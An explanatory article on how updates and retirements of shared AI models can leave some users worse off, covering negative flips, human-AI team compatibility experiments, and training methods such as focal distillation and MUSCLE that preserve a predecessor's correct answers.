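# When updating or retiring a shared AI model leaves some users worse off

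## How a shared model is changed, and how an update can help most users and hurt some

A shared AI model is one trained model that serves many people and computer programs at once. Most commercial large language models, which write text and code on request, work this way. The provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs the model on servers it controls, and users send requests over the internet rather than holding their own copies. When the provider changes or withdraws the model, it therefore does so for everyone who depends on it, whatever they use it for.

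Such changes are routine. In November 2026, OpenAI's list of models due to shut down between 1 December 2026 and 1 April 2027 had 34 entries, several of which covered more than one version.

### Two routes to the same model

Most people use a model through a chat product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The product sends what they type to a model, along with instructions and settings that the company has chosen. Some users, usually paying ones, can pick a model from a menu, and the rest get the default. In both cases, the provider decides which models are available.

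Programs reach a shared model through an application programming interface (API), a channel that one piece of software uses to send requests to another. Each request contains the name of a model and some input. In a sample from OpenAI's *Libraries*, a guide for developers, the name is "gpt-5" and the input is an instruction to write a one-sentence bedtime story about a unicorn. OpenAI's servers run the model of that name and return the text. A firm that sells a tool for reviewing contracts can build it on such requests, adding its own screens and instructions. Its customers then depend on the model that writes the answers, though they may never learn which one it is.

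Whether a program gets an updated model depends largely on the model name it requests. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a general name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. On 13 January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed the alias gpt-realtime-mini, which belongs to a small voice model, to a snapshot from December 2025. From that day, a program that requested gpt-realtime-mini got a different model, even though its code had not changed. Developers who wanted the earlier version had to request gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06.

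Requesting one exact snapshot is called pinning. OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends it and warns that a prompt that works on one snapshot may behave differently on the next. It also recommends that developers run evals, which are tests of their own application on a set of sample cases. Developers can't always tell from a name whether it is a snapshot or an alias. For example, OpenAI's reference page *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists gpt-5.6-sol as a snapshot, although the name has no date, and gpt-5.6 as an alias for it.

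### Three kinds of change

A provider can update a model without changing its name. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-5.5 Instant to make its answers easier to read, with fewer overlong or bullet-heavy replies, but kept its name in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The same update removed canvas, a separate workspace for editing text and code, from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking. Sometimes the provider changes only what surrounds the trained model. In January 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how two of its API models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, handled image inputs. It kept the models' names but advised developers who worked with images to rerun their tests.

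A new default changes which model serves the people who have not chosen one. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for every logged-in ChatGPT user. A new model can also have different default settings. In the API, GPT-5 defaulted to a medium amount of reasoning (intermediate text that the model produces before its answer), but its successor, GPT-5.1, defaulted to none. A developer who had never set the reasoning level would therefore switch reasoning off just by changing the model's name in the code.

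Retirement removes a model altogether, and in the API it has two dates. At deprecation, the provider announces that it will retire the model, which keeps working for the time being. At shutdown, the model stops answering requests. The time between the two is the notice period, which is meant for developers to migrate, or move their applications to another model. OpenAI deprecated GPT-5 on 11 June 2026 and set its shutdown for 11 December, giving six months' notice. The alias gpt-5 and the dated snapshot behind it share that shutdown date, so pinning protects a developer from updates but not from retirement. Terms vary slightly between companies. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* uses "retired" for a model past its shutdown date, and requests to such a model fail.

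In a chat product, a model can be retired without any request failing. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models, so users who reopened an old chat continued it with GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. The API shutdown date for GPT-5.1 is 1 April 2027, so developers can keep building on the model for more than a year after ChatGPT users lost access to it.

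### Why a higher score can hide losses

Providers generally present a new version as an improvement, and on average it may well be one, but the average doesn't show who gains and who loses. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, give the example of photo software whose new version makes fewer mistakes overall but missorts some pictures that the old version sorted correctly. To the owner of those pictures, each new mistake is a step backward. They use "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and "positive flip" for an old mistake that the new model corrects. The paper is about image classification, but the terms fit any task whose answers are right or wrong.

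Flips and accuracy stand in a simple relation. The old model's correct answers consist of the cases that both models get right plus the negative flips. The new model's correct answers consist of the cases that both get right plus the positive flips. Subtract the old total from the new one and the shared cases cancel out, which leaves:

change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) ÷ number of cases

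Take a test of 1,000 tasks on which accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, with 70 positive and 30 negative flips.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 770 | 30 (negative flips) | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 70 (positive flips) | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The gain of 40 tasks is 70 positive flips minus 30 negative ones. The same four-point gain could have come from 40 positive flips and no negative ones or, at the other extreme, from 200 positive flips (every task the old model failed) and 160 negative ones. Someone who sees only the two accuracy figures cannot tell these updates apart. They also need the negative flip rate, the share of all cases that are negative flips (3% in the table). Some training methods aim to reduce this rate.

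A loss of three per cent would be small for a user whose work resembled the whole test, but few people's work does. Suppose that the 30 lost tasks all involve reading amounts from a particular style of invoice, and that a bookkeeper sends the model 100 requests a day. Of these, 80 are of exactly that sort, and the other 20 are a fair sample of the remaining 970 tasks. The old model got all 80 invoices right and about 16 of the other 20. The new model gets all 80 invoices wrong and about 17 of the other 20 right. The update raises the test score from 80% to 84% but lowers the bookkeeper's accuracy from about 96% to about 17%.

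The bookkeeper is an extreme case, but on the same assumptions, the update leaves a user worse off whenever the kind of task the model can no longer do makes up more than about 7% of their work. Below that share, the improvement on other tasks outweighs the loss. A user who works mostly on the 70 newly solved tasks gains as much as the bookkeeper loses.

The example assumes that the new model fails on the bookkeeper's invoices every time. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so if the old model passes a test once and the new model fails it once, the difference may be chance. A careful tester runs each case several times before concluding that the new model does worse on it.

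### Wrong answers, broken software and lost familiarity

The bookkeeper's loss consists of wrong answers. This kind of loss is the easiest to define, because negative flips can be counted, but it can be hard to notice. A wrong amount from the new model looks like any other amount, so the error goes unnoticed unless somebody checks.

An update can also break software, even when the new model's answers are just as good. Programs rely on requests and replies having a certain form. Many, for example, set their own temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. OpenAI dropped support for custom temperatures in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests to that version now return an error if they include it. A developer who moves a program with a custom temperature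 to GPT-6 Astra or that version of Anthropic's API has to rewrite its requests, and perhaps find another way to make the answers more consistent or more varied.

A new model can also break a program by changing the form of the reply. OpenAI's models return a list of items, often with the text of the answer first. But the list can include records of reasoning or tool calls, and OpenAI warns developers not to assume that the answer comes first. A program that makes this assumption can work for months with one model and then pick up the wrong item from the next. Providers sometimes shut down endpoints, the API addresses to which programs send particular types of request. OpenAI shut down a group of them, the Assistants API, on 26 August 2026. Developers had to move programs built on it to a different interface, even if they were content with the model they had.

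These failures tend to be easier to notice than wrong answers, because the developer sees an error message or an empty screen. They also tend to be total, since an application that cannot send a valid request gets no benefit from a more capable model.

Accuracy scores don't measure the loss of a model's style or of a user's familiarity with it. Someone who writes fiction with a model may value its tone, or may have learned over months how to phrase requests to get the right result. A successor can answer every factual question correctly and still be worse for that person. Providers acknowledge this loss. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it described tone, relevance and conversational flow as "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks". Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that some users find a particular model especially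 useful or compelling even when newer ones are more capable. Users can recover part of what they lost. On a support page for people whose model has been retired, Anthropic suggests having Claude review the conversations they liked best and write instructions for itself from them, though it cautions that such methods "can only go so far".

Style changes are also the hardest to call errors, because no test with an answer key can settle which style is right. The GPT-5.5 Instant update made replies shorter, with fewer bullet points. That is an improvement for readers who found the old replies tiring and a nuisance for anyone who used the bullet points as a checklist.

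### A spillover between users

In each of these cases, the people who lose did not ask for the change. The provider made it for other users, or for the average user, but it altered everyone's service because everyone shares the model. Economists study effects of this kind, called spillovers, in which a change made for some people affects others who had no part in it.

ChatGPT lets users choose how long its reasoning models work on a question. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. People on Standard who would rather have waited for a more thorough answer got the shorter time too. OpenAI also unintentionally shortened the Extended setting, which exists for people who want more reasoning, and restored it on 4 February.

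When one customer's complaint leads to a repair, thousands who never complained get it too, which is a large part of the appeal of a shared model. Developers can skip an update made for somebody else by pinning their application to a fixed snapshot of the model. ChatGPT users have less protection. They can pick another model from the menu if there is one, but they cannot keep last month's version of the one they use.

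Providers give several reasons for not solving this problem by keeping every version running for whoever wants it. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models to the public are roughly proportional to the number of models served, and it retires old ones to free capacity for new ones. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it would ideally keep them all available indefinitely if not for that cost. OpenAI (2026) said it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT so it could concentrate on improving the models that most people use. Safety is another reason. OpenAI describes the models that replace older ones as safer as well as more capable, and it reserves the right to shorten a notice period over a safety concern. A weakness in an old model remains for as long as the model is in service, unless someone fixes it.

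Keeping an old model can also hurt other users, because running it for a few devoted users takes computing capacity that the provider then cannot give to everyone else. The bookkeeper who asks to keep the old version is therefore also asking other people to make do with less capacity.

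## An experiment in which a more accurate model made joint decisions worse

The bookkeeper in the invoice example used every answer the model gave, but many people learn with practice which answers to rely on and which to check. This helps them catch many of the model's mistakes. An update can make this knowledge out of date, and a more accurate model can then lead to worse decisions.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game and with models trained on real data. Their shorter paper on the same work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict whether discharged patients will have to return to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate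 but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting the model and makes wrong decisions about some of those patients.

### A game about defective boxes

In the game, a player and an AI system called Marvin inspected a series of boxes. Marvin recommended labeling each box "defective" or "not defective". The player could accept the recommendation or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing, to reflect the time it takes to do a task oneself. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

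Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern. It might, for example, be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else. Players knew Marvin's accuracy and the payoffs, and they could see features such as colour, shape and size. They had to work out the pattern from their score, which changed after each box. The game assigned the true labels at random, so players could learn only when to trust Marvin, not how to spot defects themselves.

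To make money, players had to know when the model was wrong. Someone who accepted every recommendation would gain 4 cents on 80 boxes out of 100 and lose 16 cents on the other 20, for a total of zero. Someone who computed everything would also earn zero. A player who had worked out the pattern of errors could accept the 80 correct recommendations, compute the other 20 and earn $3.20.

The players were workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Bansal (2021) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, that a first round of games without updates had 25 workers for each version of the game. The researchers excluded the bottom quarter of these workers to filter out spammers. Players who could correctly describe when Marvin was wrong scored highest. Those who misunderstood the pattern or were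 unsure of it scored lowest.

The main experiment ran for 150 boxes. At the 75th, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% in one of three ways. For one group, Marvin kept the same pattern of mistakes but made fewer of them. Another group got a compatible update, which introduced no new mistakes. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. The third group got an incompatible update, which was just as accurate overall but made mistakes on boxes that Marvin had previously got right.

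The compatible update raised the players' scores. After the incompatible update, while players were learning the new pattern, their scores fell below the level the researchers expected with no update. Scores then stabilised. The researchers estimated the no-update level from the earlier games, rather than from a separate group, by assuming that players would have learned all they could by the 75th box. The claim that players would have done better with the old Marvin depends on that assumption, unlike the comparison between the two kinds of update.

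### How trust turns into error

The game's payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose 20 of every 100 boxes are blue squares, and a player has learned that Marvin is wrong about them. She computes those herself and accepts Marvin's answers for the rest. An incompatible update then makes Marvin right about all the blue squares but wrong about 15 red circles.

At first, she still computes the 20 blue squares, so she gains nothing from Marvin's improvement on them. She also still accepts the other 80 recommendations, of which only 65 are now correct. She earns $2.60 on those and loses $2.40 on the 15 red circles. Her score drops from $3.20 to $0.20, although Marvin makes five fewer mistakes.

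| Per 100 boxes | Marvin's accuracy | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update, old habits | 85% | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update, old habits | 85% | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |
| Either update, new pattern learned | 85% | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

Her score depends on how many of the answers she accepts are wrong. Before the update, none were, because she had learned to compute the answer for every box that Marvin got wrong. The update removes 20 mistakes that she was already avoiding and adds 15 that she doesn't yet know to avoid.

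Once she learns the new pattern, she is only slightly better off than before. Over the 75 boxes left in the game, perfect play with the new Marvin earns 15 cents more than perfect play with the old one. Each new mistake that she accepts leaves her 20 cents worse off, because she loses 16 cents instead of gaining 4. A single new mistake therefore outweighs everything she could gain from the update before the game ends. With a smaller penalty or a longer game, the update could increase her earnings. The researchers chose a heavy penalty to imitate work such as medicine, where the harm from a wrong decision is much greater than the benefit of a right one.

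### Measuring compatibility

To measure how much of an old model's reliability survives an update, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility score = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model gets right

A compatibility score of 1 means the new model makes no new mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the old model got 800 right and the new one kept 770 of them, so the score is 770 ÷ 800, or about 96%. The 30 negative flips account for the other 4%. They made up 3% of all tasks, but the score counts only the tasks that the old model got right.

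The score counts every loss, including losses in places where a particular user never trusted the model. Because users trust the model in different places, the same update can harm one and not another. The paper calls an update locally compatible if it keeps the correct answers that a given user relies on, and globally compatible if it keeps all of the old model's correct answers. A globally compatible update is safe for every user, so it is the natural goal for a shared model, whose developer can't track what each user believes about it. According to the paper, though, global compatibility is hard to achieve in full.

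To see how compatible ordinary updates are, the researchers trained models to predict whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay and whether a patient would die in hospital. They trained each old model on 200 examples and each new one on 5,000, using both logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a small neural network. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

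| Method | Prediction | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

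Every new model was better than the old one, but none kept more than 76% of the old one's correct answers. In the worst case, the new model got 60% of those answers wrong. The size of the improvement was a poor predictor of compatibility. The neural networks for reoffending and for death in hospital improved by similar amounts, but one kept 53% of the old correct answers and the other 76%. These scores are not estimates for today's chatbots, because a model trained on 200 examples is a weak starting point and some of its correct answers will have been luck.

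### A penalty for new mistakes

Ordinary training pays no attention to the previous model. It adjusts the new one to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get further from the right answers. A mistake counts the same whether or not it is new. Bansal and colleagues added a second term, which they call dissonance:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

The dissonance is the new model's ordinary loss on a case if the old model got that case right, and zero otherwise. The developer chooses λ (lambda). If λ is 1, training gives the cases that the old model got right twice as much weight as the others.

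They also tried two versions that trained the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, either on every case or only where the old model was right. Both did worse than penalizing new mistakes, because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable.

As they increased λ, compatibility rose, at first with little loss of performance. Further gains in compatibility reduced performance more, because a model that must keep nearly all of the old correct answers has less room to improve elsewhere. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an account of the work by members of the team, suggests that developers explain to users how the model has changed when compatibility would reduce accuracy too much. That could shorten the period of relearning, though the experiment did not test it.

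### Old mistakes and new ones

The compatibility score shows how many old successes survive, but not whether the mistakes that remain are ones that users already know. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, use two measures. Backward trust compatibility is the same as the compatibility score. Backward error compatibility is the share of the new model's mistakes that the old model also made:

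backward error compatibility = cases that both models get wrong ÷ cases that the new model gets wrong

On the same 1,000 tasks, another update could introduce the same 30 mistakes as the original update but fix many more of the old ones.

| | Original update | Larger improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 770 | 770 |
| New mistakes | 30 | 30 |
| Old mistakes fixed | 70 | 190 |
| Old mistakes remaining | 130 | 10 |
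| New model's accuracy | 84% | 96% |
| Backward trust compatibility | 96% | 96% |
| Backward error compatibility | 81% | 25% |

Suppose a user knows all the old model's weak spots and keeps checking them. The user catches 130 of the 160 mistakes after the original update, but only 10 of the 40 after the larger improvement, when 190 of the 200 checks are unnecessary. The user misses 30 mistakes in both cases. A very good update can therefore have low backward error compatibility, but this means that the user's old checks catch few of the remaining mistakes.

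### From the game to a shared chatbot

Players could learn when Marvin would be wrong because its mistakes followed a simple rule. In another version of the game, Marvin was wrong 85% of the time when the rule applied and 15% of the time when it didn't. Bansal found that players hardly learned this pattern, and the share making the best choice stayed close to 50%. When a model's mistakes are that scattered, users know less about when it fails, so an update makes less of their knowledge outdated, though they may still trust the model too much. Knowing the pattern also matters less when people can check an answer quickly, as a programmer can by running code.

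People also learn the weak spots of more realistic systems. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants working with machine-translated speech got better at picking out problematic sentences as they gained experience. The study did not update the system, so it doesn't test whether an update would then make people's decisions worse.

Each player in the game also had their own Marvin. Users of a shared model learn to trust it on different kinds of work, so an update can be consistent with one person's experience but not another's. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted the penalty on new mistakes to individual users, represented by groups in a dataset, such as wives, husbands and children. One method improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 72% for wives but worsened it by 21% for children. Fitting the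 penalty to each user requires training more than one model, which loses some of the savings from sharing one, but a provider that trains only one has to choose which users' experience to protect.

Feedback in the game was immediate, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient returns to hospital, and a bookkeeper may never hear about a wrong amount. Slow feedback makes it harder for users to learn a model's weak spots, but it also means that users whose trust is out of date after an update keep making mistakes for longer.

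An announcement could warn users to check more carefully. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Pareek and colleagues in which just telling users about an update helped repair trust after failures, but restoring trust doesn't show users where the new mistakes are. The paper also cites work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that users often kept trusting a system even when an update made it perform worse.

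Changes in a model's explanations might serve as a warning too. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) changed the explanations that accompanied a model's advice on poisonous mushrooms and risky loans, but not the advice itself. Participants noticed the difference, but there was no reliable evidence that it affected how often they followed the advice. Since the advice contained no new mistakes, the study can't show whether participants would have caught any.

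Searches for studies from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of the team experiment with a language model, although one may exist. The closest evidence is *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), which examined the chat logs of 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. The variety of their expressions suggested that a new model may prompt people to explore again rather than just carry over old habits. That would help them discover new weaknesses, but the analysis measured how they wrote to the model, not how well they made decisions with it.

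Those users had chosen to try GPT-4 and knew they were using a different model, but users don't always know when a model has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to five chatbots over 30 days. On 27 September, the French company Mistral's chatbot switched to a new version of its service, which users saw mainly as a renamed option. Its judgments of presidential actions became more cautious all at once, and their average distance from the other four chatbots' judgments fell by 40%. These questions have no answer key, so the shift can't be counted as a loss of accuracy. But anyone who had learned what to expect from the old version had little reason to suspect it had been replaced.

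## Training a new model to keep its predecessor's correct answers

Users can do little about new mistakes if they don't know that a model has changed. But the developer has both versions and can compare their answers before release. It can also train the new model to make fewer new mistakes. Researchers developed most methods for such training on image classifiers, whose answers are plainly right or wrong, and later adapted some of them to language models.

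### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Yan and colleagues write the negative flip rate (NFR) as a formula:

NFR = (1 ÷ N) × Σ 1(old answer right and new answer wrong)

Here N is the number of test cases, and Σ means a sum over all of them. 1(…) equals 1 for a case that meets the condition and 0 otherwise. A developer could get an NFR of zero by releasing the old model again, so the NFR means little without the new model's error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong.

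Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same neural network, ResNet-152, both trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Their accuracy was equal, so negative and positive flips had to balance. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore give an NFR of 5.2%, with about one image in 19 going from right to wrong and no gain in overall accuracy.

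A network can reach about the same accuracy in many ways, and which cases it gets wrong depends partly on chance. Some negative flips are therefore unnecessary for improvement, and a developer may be able to avoid them without lowering the model's overall accuracy.

Real upgrades also cause flips. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still gave an NFR of about 3%. Moving from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 reduced the error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%, but the NFR was 4.9%. For every 1,000 images, the upgrade fixed about 93 old mistakes and introduced 49 new ones.

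### Focal distillation

Yan and colleagues tried giving more weight in training to the cases that the old model got right, as the penalty in the human-AI team experiments did, but this worked poorly. Between two ResNet-18 networks, it lowered the NFR from 6.4% to 5.7% on ImageNet. On iNaturalist, another collection of photographs, it raised the NFR from 7.8% to 11.1%. They found it hard to choose a weight large enough to help without making the network merely memorize its training images.

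Their own method, focal distillation, gives the new model more to learn from. Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs. For each training image, the method has five steps:

1. The old model gives every category a score. These scores show which categories it considered likely, as well as the one it chose.
2. The new model scores the same categories.
3. The training program calculates the ordinary loss from the new model's scores and the correct label.
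4. It adds a penalty for the distance between the two models' scores. The penalty is larger if the old model got the image right.
5. It adjusts the new model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, to reduce the total.

As a formula:

total loss = ordinary loss + (α + β × r) × distance between the scores

The value of r is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The developer chooses α, the strength of the pull towards the old model on every image, and β, the extra strength on images the old model got right. Yan and colleagues mostly used α = 1 and β = 5, which makes the pull six times as strong on images the old model got right as on those it got wrong.

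The method worked better in these tests when the new model also imitated the old one's mistakes. When the researchers set α to zero, so that the new model imitated only correct answers, the NFR between two ResNet-18 networks fell only from 6.4% to 5.3%. Ordinary distillation, which imitates all answers equally, reduced it to 3.9%, and imitating all answers with extra weight on the correct ones reduced it to 2.4%. The researchers' explanation is that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images before it can reproduce the correct part. Setting β too high also failed. At β = 20, the NFR rose to 6.9% and the error rate to 33.6%.

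The next table compares ordinary training with focal distillation on ImageNet. The last column gives the number of old mistakes that ordinary training would have fixed but focal distillation did not, for each new mistake that focal distillation avoided. It is calculated from the rule that the change in accuracy equals positive flips minus negative flips.

| Update | Error rate, ordinary → focal | NFR, ordinary → focal | Fixes lost per new mistake avoided |
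|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, retrained | 30.3% → 30.5% | 6.4% → 2.4% | 1.0 |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 25.9% → 26.5% | 4.9% → 2.9% | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 22.9% → 23.8% | 4.0% → 2.6% | 1.7 |
| Same network, more training images | 23.7% → 24.8% | 4.0% → 2.9% | 2.1 |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, more training images | 23.8% → 27.9% | 3.6% → 2.4% | 4.3 |

Focal distillation reduced new mistakes in every case, but it also lowered the new model's accuracy. The loss was slight when the old and new models differed only in their random starting weights. When both the network and its training data improved, focal distillation prevented about 11 new mistakes per 1,000 images but left about 49 old ones that the upgrade would otherwise have fixed. This reduced the upgrade's accuracy gain by roughly a third.

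Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much worse a new mistake is than an old one. For a user who already checks the old model's weak spots, a new mistake could easily do more harm than one or two familiar ones. To justify the exchange in the last row, it would have to do more than four times as much harm as a familiar one. A user who never learned where the old model failed has no reason to accept any of these exchanges.

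### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. Yan and colleagues trained 16 ResNet-18 networks from different random starts and averaged their scores for each image. They then built a second ensemble of 16 in the same way and treated it as the update. The NFR between the two ensembles was 1.7%, compared with 6.4% between two single networks.

Averaging works because many of a network's mistakes depend on its random start. A mistake that only one or two members make has little effect on the average, so the old and new ensembles give more similar answers than two single networks do. Larger ensembles flipped fewer answers, even after their accuracy had stopped improving. The method also doesn't require training the new model to imitate the old one. An ensemble of ResNet-50 networks that replaced an ensemble of ResNet-18 networks had an NFR of 1.6% and an error rate of 22.2%,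 both lower than those of a single ResNet-50 trained with focal distillation.

The ensemble needs far more computation than a single network because all 16 of its networks have to process every image. The ResNet-18 ensemble had 187 million parameters, or learned numbers, compared with 12 million for one network. Yan and colleagues consider this impractical for large systems and treat the ensemble as a target for methods that need less computation. These low rates also come from pairs in which the old model was an ensemble too, so a provider whose current model is a single network could not get them just by making the next one an ensemble.

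### Averaged weights, stored answers and resistance to attack

One way to avoid the running costs is to average the models' weights instead of their answers, which leaves a single model to run. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, used this for text classifiers that receive new training data. They started from the old model, trained it further on the old and new data together, and then mixed the two sets of weights:

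final weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

The result is the new model when α is 0 and the old model when α is 1. On Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank's virtual assistant, the old model was 82.8% accurate. Ordinary retraining raised this to 86.2%, with an NFR of 3.0%. Mixing the two models cut the NFR to 0.8% but lowered accuracy to 85.5%. On requests to a general virtual assistant, mixing cut the NFR from 3.3% to 1.4% with no loss of accuracy.

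A developer can change α after training, for example in response to complaints, without retraining the model. But the models being mixed must be related. When Schumann and colleagues mixed the old model with one trained separately on the same data, most of the mixtures were inaccurate. Mixing also didn't reduce the NFR when a news classifier had to learn a new category. The rate was 3.6%, compared with 3.5% for ordinary retraining. The method suits a classifier that gets more data every month, but it can't combine two models with different designs.

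Some applications store a model's answers, and their developers don't have to replace all of them when a new model arrives. A photo service, for example, may keep the tags that an earlier model gave to millions of pictures. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, estimate how likely each possible tag is to be correct, using the answers of successive models and each model's known accuracy. They replace a stored tag only if

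probability that the new tag is right ÷ probability that the old tag is right > cost of a negative flip ÷ benefit of a positive flip

If a new mistake does ten times as much harm as a correction does good, the new tag should replace the old one only if it is more than ten times as likely to be right. In a test on 25,000 images over a series of 16 updates, always accepting the latest model's answer led to a final accuracy of 79.2% and 24,214 negative flips. Applying the ten-to-one rule reduced the final accuracy to 77.0% and the number of negative flips to 2,112.

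Under this rule, the developer must state how bad a new mistake is, and different data owners can give different answers. The bookkeeper from the earlier example could use the rule to protect amounts the old model had read from past invoices, but it wouldn't help with future invoices, which have no stored answers.

A new model can also lose robustness to attacks. An attacker can sometimes make a classifier fail by changing an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "robustness negative flip" for a case in which such an attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one. A new model can introduce these flips even if it resists more attacks overall. In malware detection, one of the paper's examples, a regression can mean that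 the new version lets through a malicious program that the old one caught.

Their training method repeatedly searches for small changes to images that fool the new model, then trains it on the altered images. It also pushes the new model to stay close to the old one where the old one withstood the attack, and close to an already trained, more robust model on every image. In their experiments, this reduced the problem more than focal distillation did. They also prove that, given enough data, training with a limit on new mistakes approaches the best model within that limit, though that model can still be less accurate than the best one without a limit.

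### A compatibility adapter for language models

In 2024, researchers at Apple and the University of California San Diego applied distillation to updates of language models. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, studied a common arrangement in which a developer takes a general language model, the base model, and trains an adapter for a particular task. An adapter is a set of changes to the base model's weights:

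weights for the task = base weights + adapter

The adapter consists of changes to one particular base model, so it doesn't fit the next one. The developer has to train a new adapter for every task, and the new model and adapter may fail where the old pair succeeded. This happened even when the researchers used the same examples and procedure to train both adapters. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, an update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but the NFR was 10.3%, meaning that about one question in ten went from right to wrong.

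MUSCLE adds a second round of training. It begins with a copy of the new task adapter, which becomes the compatibility adapter, and has it predict each token (a word or part of a word) in the training examples. Where the prediction is correct, training pulls the adapter towards the new model's probabilities. Where it is wrong, training pulls it towards the old model's:

loss = average over all tokens of [m × distance from old model + (1 − m) × distance from new model]

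The value of m is 1 where the adapter's current prediction is wrong and 0 where it is right. Only training requires the old model. After training, the developer runs the new base model with the compatibility adapter, at no extra cost per request.

Focal distillation trains the new model to imitate the old one most strongly where the old one was right. MUSCLE instead trains it to imitate the old model wherever the new one currently fails, even if the old one fails there too. Echterhoff and colleagues justify this by arguing that users may have found ways to cope with familiar mistakes. This rule also worked best of the several they compared on PIQA, a test of practical reasoning about physical objects. For the Llama update, it reduced negative flips by 34%, compared with 26% for imitating the old model everywhere and 20% for imitating it only where it was right.

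The results varied greatly between updates. In the table below, Phi is a family of small Microsoft models, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test and update | Old accuracy | New accuracy, ordinary → MUSCLE | NFR, ordinary → MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, Llama 1 to 2 | 72.7% | 72.9% → 79.5% | 10.3% → 6.1% |
| PIQA, Llama 1 to 2 | 74.9% | 74.8% → 79.3% | 11.6% → 7.6% |
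| HellaSwag, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 69.8% | 78.0% → 77.9% | 3.1% → 3.3% |
| GSM8K, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 30.0% | 48.2% → 50.7% | 5.9% → 4.2% |
| GSM8K, Phi 1 to 1.5 | 3.4% | 30.0% → 27.0% | 2.0% → 2.0% |

For the Llama updates, MUSCLE avoided new mistakes and fixed more old ones. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the compatibility adapter combines knowledge from the two models, much as an ensemble does. Some of the gain may come from the extra round of training, which the ordinary adapters did not get. The method helped most when the two models were about equally accurate and least when the new one was far better.

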